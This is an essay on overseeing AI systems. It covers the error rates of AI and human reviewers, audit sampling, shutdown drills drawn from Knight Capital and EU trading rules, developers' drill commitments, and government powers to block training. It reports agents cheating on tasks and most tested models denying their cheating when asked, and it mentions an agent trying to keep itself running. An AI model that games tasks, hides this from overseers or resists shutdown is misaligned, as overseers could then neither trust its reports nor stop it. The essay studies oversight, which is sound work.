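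This many false alarms would be a serious problem when faults are rare. If GPT-5.5 reviewed 10,000 actions, of which 80 were faulty, it would flag 72 of the faulty ones and about 2,800 sound ones, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct. It could still be useful for screening, because people would examine fewer than 3,000 actions instead of 10,000. Newer models may well do better, and these tasks were chosen because weaker models found them hard.

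Using two AI reviewers doesn't catch every mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two models agreed on 93.6% of runs when judging whether agents had cheated. People then labelled some cases chosen to be difficult. Of 23 such cases on which the models agreed, their verdict matched the human label in 18. This sample was too small and too difficult to give a general error rate, but it suggests that AI reviewers can make the same mistakes. People can remove false alarms by checking what an AI reviewer flags, as NIST did in its search for cheating, but those checks won't find cheating the reviewer missed.

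A reviewer has an advantage when it is much more capable than the agent it checks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used recent models to find mistakes in conversations with much older ones, and treats the recent models as reliable reviewers because of that gap. The strongest agents, whose work most needs checking, have no such reviewer.

People also have difficulty checking AI answers. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an AI model's answer and could research it online. The research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, and a list of suggested questions to look into gave no overall improvement. In an earlier experiment with an older model, people who consulted the model got 69% of answers right, while the model alone got 75%.

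These people weren't experts, and a software engineer auditing code would probably do better. But finished work that looks convincing could sway her too. She might avoid this by deciding what a correct result would look like before she sees the agent's. The reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* took a similar precaution by judging each record without seeing the AI reviewer's verdict.

She shouldn't rely on asking the agent, either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all of them cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

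### Harm before the audit, and people nobody draws

The EDPS accepts that organisations making huge numbers of automated decisions may have to review only a sample, but it has two main objections. The review usually comes after the decision has taken effect, so the harm may already have happened. And people whose cases aren't sampled may suffer an error that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for a group they belong to.

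Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide whose benefits to stop. The office stops 10,000 people's benefits a year, and 2% of these decisions are wrong. If it audits 100 of the decisions at random, it will find about two of the 200 mistakes. It can then correct the system, which helps future claimants, but the other 198 people have already lost their money.

The office could delay acting on the decisions and keep paying everyone while it audits 150 from each batch of 1,000. If 2% of the decisions in a batch are wrong, it has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake, and can then hold back the whole batch for a closer look. This protects people whose own cases weren't drawn, at the cost of some extra payments to people who no longer qualify. Similarly, a company could keep files for 30 days after an agent deletes them, so that an auditor has time to recover them.

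Some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, can't be undone, however soon someone notices. Someone should review every one of these before it takes effect, instead of auditing a random sample. The EDPS regards oversight at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. If there are too many such actions to review, the organisation probably shouldn't let the agent take them.

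EDPS also recommends samples that represent different groups, and more frequent review where the risk is high or the system is unsure. In the welfare example, suppose 200 of the 10,000 people have an unusual kind of income, and the system gets 10% of their cases wrong. A random 3% sample would include only about six of these people and have a 47% chance of finding a mistake in their cases. Auditing 60 of them would raise that chance to more than 99%.

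*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that uses a score of the AI's confidence to decide which cases to review. The method guarantees a limit on the overall error rate, even if the AI adapts to earlier audits. However, it assumes that an audit always catches the error, and the limit could still allow many errors in one small group.

Auditors can check some kinds of action more often than others and still follow Christiano's idea if developers give the less-audited kinds more weight in training. Without that weighting, the agent will learn mainly to be careful with the actions that auditors check most. But the weighting also means that a single mistaken verdict on a rarely audited kind of action has a large effect.

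As with tax returns, every kind of action also needs some chance of being audited. But even a well-designed sample misses most individual mistakes, so anyone whose benefits are stopped needs a way to request a human review, whether or not their case was selected for audit.

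## Rehearsing the shutdown of an AI system

If an audit finds a serious fault, the overseer may have to decide whether to switch the whole system off. Stockbrokers have more experience of this than AI developers because they already let programs trade on their own at high speed.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital began making stock trades that no customer had ordered. It made four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on them. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

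The loss began with a stopping mechanism that had broken while out of use. The program divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of it, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once an order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, moved the counting function in 2005, and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. Knight had reused an old setting to switch on the new code, and on the eighth server this setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was full.

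Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Knight's system sent them 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw many trades building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the program, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit.

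Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A drill with a simulated runaway program would probably have exposed this gap.

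However, a test had already cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. In October 2011 it used made-up data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to quote prices. Knight corrected the system involved and added a check to its list for future exercises, but didn't examine whether its other programs could also send mistaken orders.

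### What European trading firms have to test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so it can cancel only some of them.

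Cancelling orders would not have saved Knight, because millions of its orders had already become trades and the program would have kept sending more. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the program and managing whatever it leaves behind, as well as a policy on using the kill function. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on.

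Every year, the firm must test its shutdown arrangements and check that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. It must keep the volume test separate from its live systems. It must also check from time to time that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

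These rules address much of what went wrong at Knight, but they mainly require tests of equipment and procedures. A firm could presumably comply by having an engineer cancel simulated orders at a scheduled time. The regulation doesn't require a surprise exercise in which a trader has to decide, with incomplete information, whether to shut down a program that may be working properly. Keeping the stress test off live systems is sensible after Knight's $7.5 million mistake, though Netflix's engineers prefer to test the live system.

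### What AI developers promised to rehearse

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI said it would hold "safety drills" to prepare for fast-moving emergencies. An internal advisory group would call for them, and the recommended minimum was one a year. The company wanted staff to practise the right responses until they became "muscle memory", and to work out how to withstand pressure from its business and culture.

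The framework includes an example that could serve as a script. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that within six months the next model will reach a critical level of hacking ability. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board doesn't overrule them, and the company stops training until it has adequate safeguards.

A drill that followed this script would test very little, because everyone agrees at every step. In a harder version, a rival could release a stronger model that morning, and the person playing the chief executive could want to continue. The advisory group would then find out how little power it has, because under the framework it can only make recommendations. The company's leaders make the decisions, including whether to hold a drill.

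Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It said it would develop procedures for pausing training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability and for restricting access to a released model in an emergency, and that it would run exercises to make sure it was ready.

The policy no longer contains that promise. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, and the governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, don't mention exercises. The company may still run them. The policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, but there is no longer a commitment to exercises for the reviewers to check.

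Anthropic has also changed when it promises to pause. Its first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.4 commits it to delays mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also says it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. A discretionary pause probably needs more rehearsal than an automatic one, because somebody has to make the decision.

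OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, so the 2023 promise is poor evidence of what the company does now. In the revised version, OpenAI writes that stronger models require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". That is a good reason to hold drills, but it doesn't show that OpenAI holds them.

Neither company originally promised to publish drill results, and Anthropic's version 3.4 doesn't report any. Outsiders can't tell a successful drill from one that never happened unless the developer publishes at least how long the stop took and what went wrong. Google's account of its disaster tests is convincing partly because it includes embarrassing failures.

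### Nineteen days without two models

Anthropic had to carry out a real shutdown on Friday 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

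Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a leading model within hours. Customers use these models over the internet, so Anthropic could cut off access without the cooperation of the customers or the models. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't do this, because anyone may be running a copy.

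It also showed how crude the switch was. The government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic argued that it had no other way to comply. A European trading firm has to be able to cancel one client's orders without affecting anyone else's. A drill might have revealed that Anthropic couldn't cut off only some of its users, though few people would have thought to rehearse a shutdown by nationality.

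Customers lost the two models with almost no warning, but could still use older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8. For someone asking occasional questions, the loss may have been only a nuisance. A company whose agents sent requests to Fable 5 would have had to redirect them and check that the older model could do the work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also have to control indirect access, for example by a foreign employee using an internal tool that relied on one of these models. A company can find out how much it depends on a newer model by switching its agents to an older one for an afternoon, a small version of Google's disaster tests.

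Anthropic's quick compliance is only weak evidence that it would withdraw its best products on its own initiative, because the government made the decision and disobeying could have had legal consequences. The episode also didn't test whether anyone could stop a training run, or an agent that was trying to keep itself running. It probably made the government's next threat more believable.

It is harder to say whether the order was justified. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and the government reversed it within three weeks. The government may have been wrong to begin with, or something may have resolved its concerns in the meantime.

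### Producing the record of one decision

People deciding whether to stop or restart an AI system need to know what it has done. Knight's staff couldn't quickly work out where the trades in their account were coming from. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a way to practise finding this out. In a proof drill, an organisation picks one recent decision that an AI system influenced and has to produce its full record before a deadline.

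In his example, a firm uses AI to sort customer complaints, and the system gives one complaint a low priority. An examiner asks why. The firm can show her an ethics statement and a chart of who is responsible for what, but has no record connecting the complaint to the decision. To pass a proof drill, it would have to produce four things:

- a timed record of what the system received and produced, what happened next, and any changes people made;
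- the model, instructions and important settings in use at the time, with approvals for any major changes;
- the main information behind the decision and where it came from;
- the person responsible for reviewing it, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a possible starting point for the deadline, which depends on the risk. If something is missing, the organisation has to assign someone to fix it and then repeat the drill.

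The exercise tests whether the organisation keeps usable records, not whether the decision was right, so a firm could pass by fully documenting a serious mistake. Its deadline is also far too long for an emergency like Knight's. A proof drill would be more useful for decisions that can wait a few days, such as whether to reverse a refused benefit claim or put a withdrawn system back into service.

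A team that chose its own case could pick one with perfect records, so it matters who chooses. A single case also proves little. If 10% of a firm's decisions have no usable record, one randomly chosen case has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, while twelve monthly drills, each using one random case, have a 72% chance. Bouzoukas's article is a proposal and reports no trial, but the idea would take few resources to try.

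### A government power to block training

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported on a new essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wanted to regulate the most advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against making this power too broad. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposed a power to block risky training.

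Officials might go years without a reason to block a training run. To practise recognising a dangerous one, they could assess invented risk reports under a realistic deadline. Some reports should contain a good reason to block the training and others should only look alarming, so that the exercise measures false alarms as well as correct decisions to block. If the organisers mixed these reports with real ones, they would have to stop any order based on an invented report before it reached a company.

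Stopping a training run is fairly easy to rehearse, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the last one. If a run costs $1 billion and lasts 90 days, a two-hour pause would waste a little over $900,000 of computing time, less than 0.1% of the total. The government could announce that it will order one such pause each quarter and choose the hour at random, which would also test whether companies respond at night and on weekends. The outside evaluators that Amodei's plan would place inside the companies could confirm that training had stopped.

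Such a drill would be much weaker evidence of whether officials would dare to issue a real order. A 60-day block would idle the machines for 720 times as long as a two-hour drill, and would cost nearly $670 million if the company had no other use for them. The company's lawyers and political allies would presumably object. A company that cooperates with a two-hour pause might also hide a run from the government, or move it abroad, if it expected a long pause.

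Officials could get some practice at real refusals if every large training run required approval. They would sometimes have to send back an incomplete application, and companies would get used to waiting for an answer. But the requirement would delay harmless projects, and officials who approved almost everything might start approving by reflex, as some users of AI agents seem to.

Amodei also suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Each wait would test whether companies hold back when the law requires it, even though they would bear the full losses from the delay. However, the waits would be poor practice for issuing an emergency order, because no official would have to make an unpopular decision.

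The government should also rehearse lifting a block, since it may impose one by mistake. Hawaii's emergency agency had not rehearsed retracting a missile alert. Organizers of an exercise could give officials new evidence that a blocked run is safe and time how long they take to let it resume. The exercise could also include an order with no legal basis, to test whether anyone in the government or the company would refuse to carry it out.
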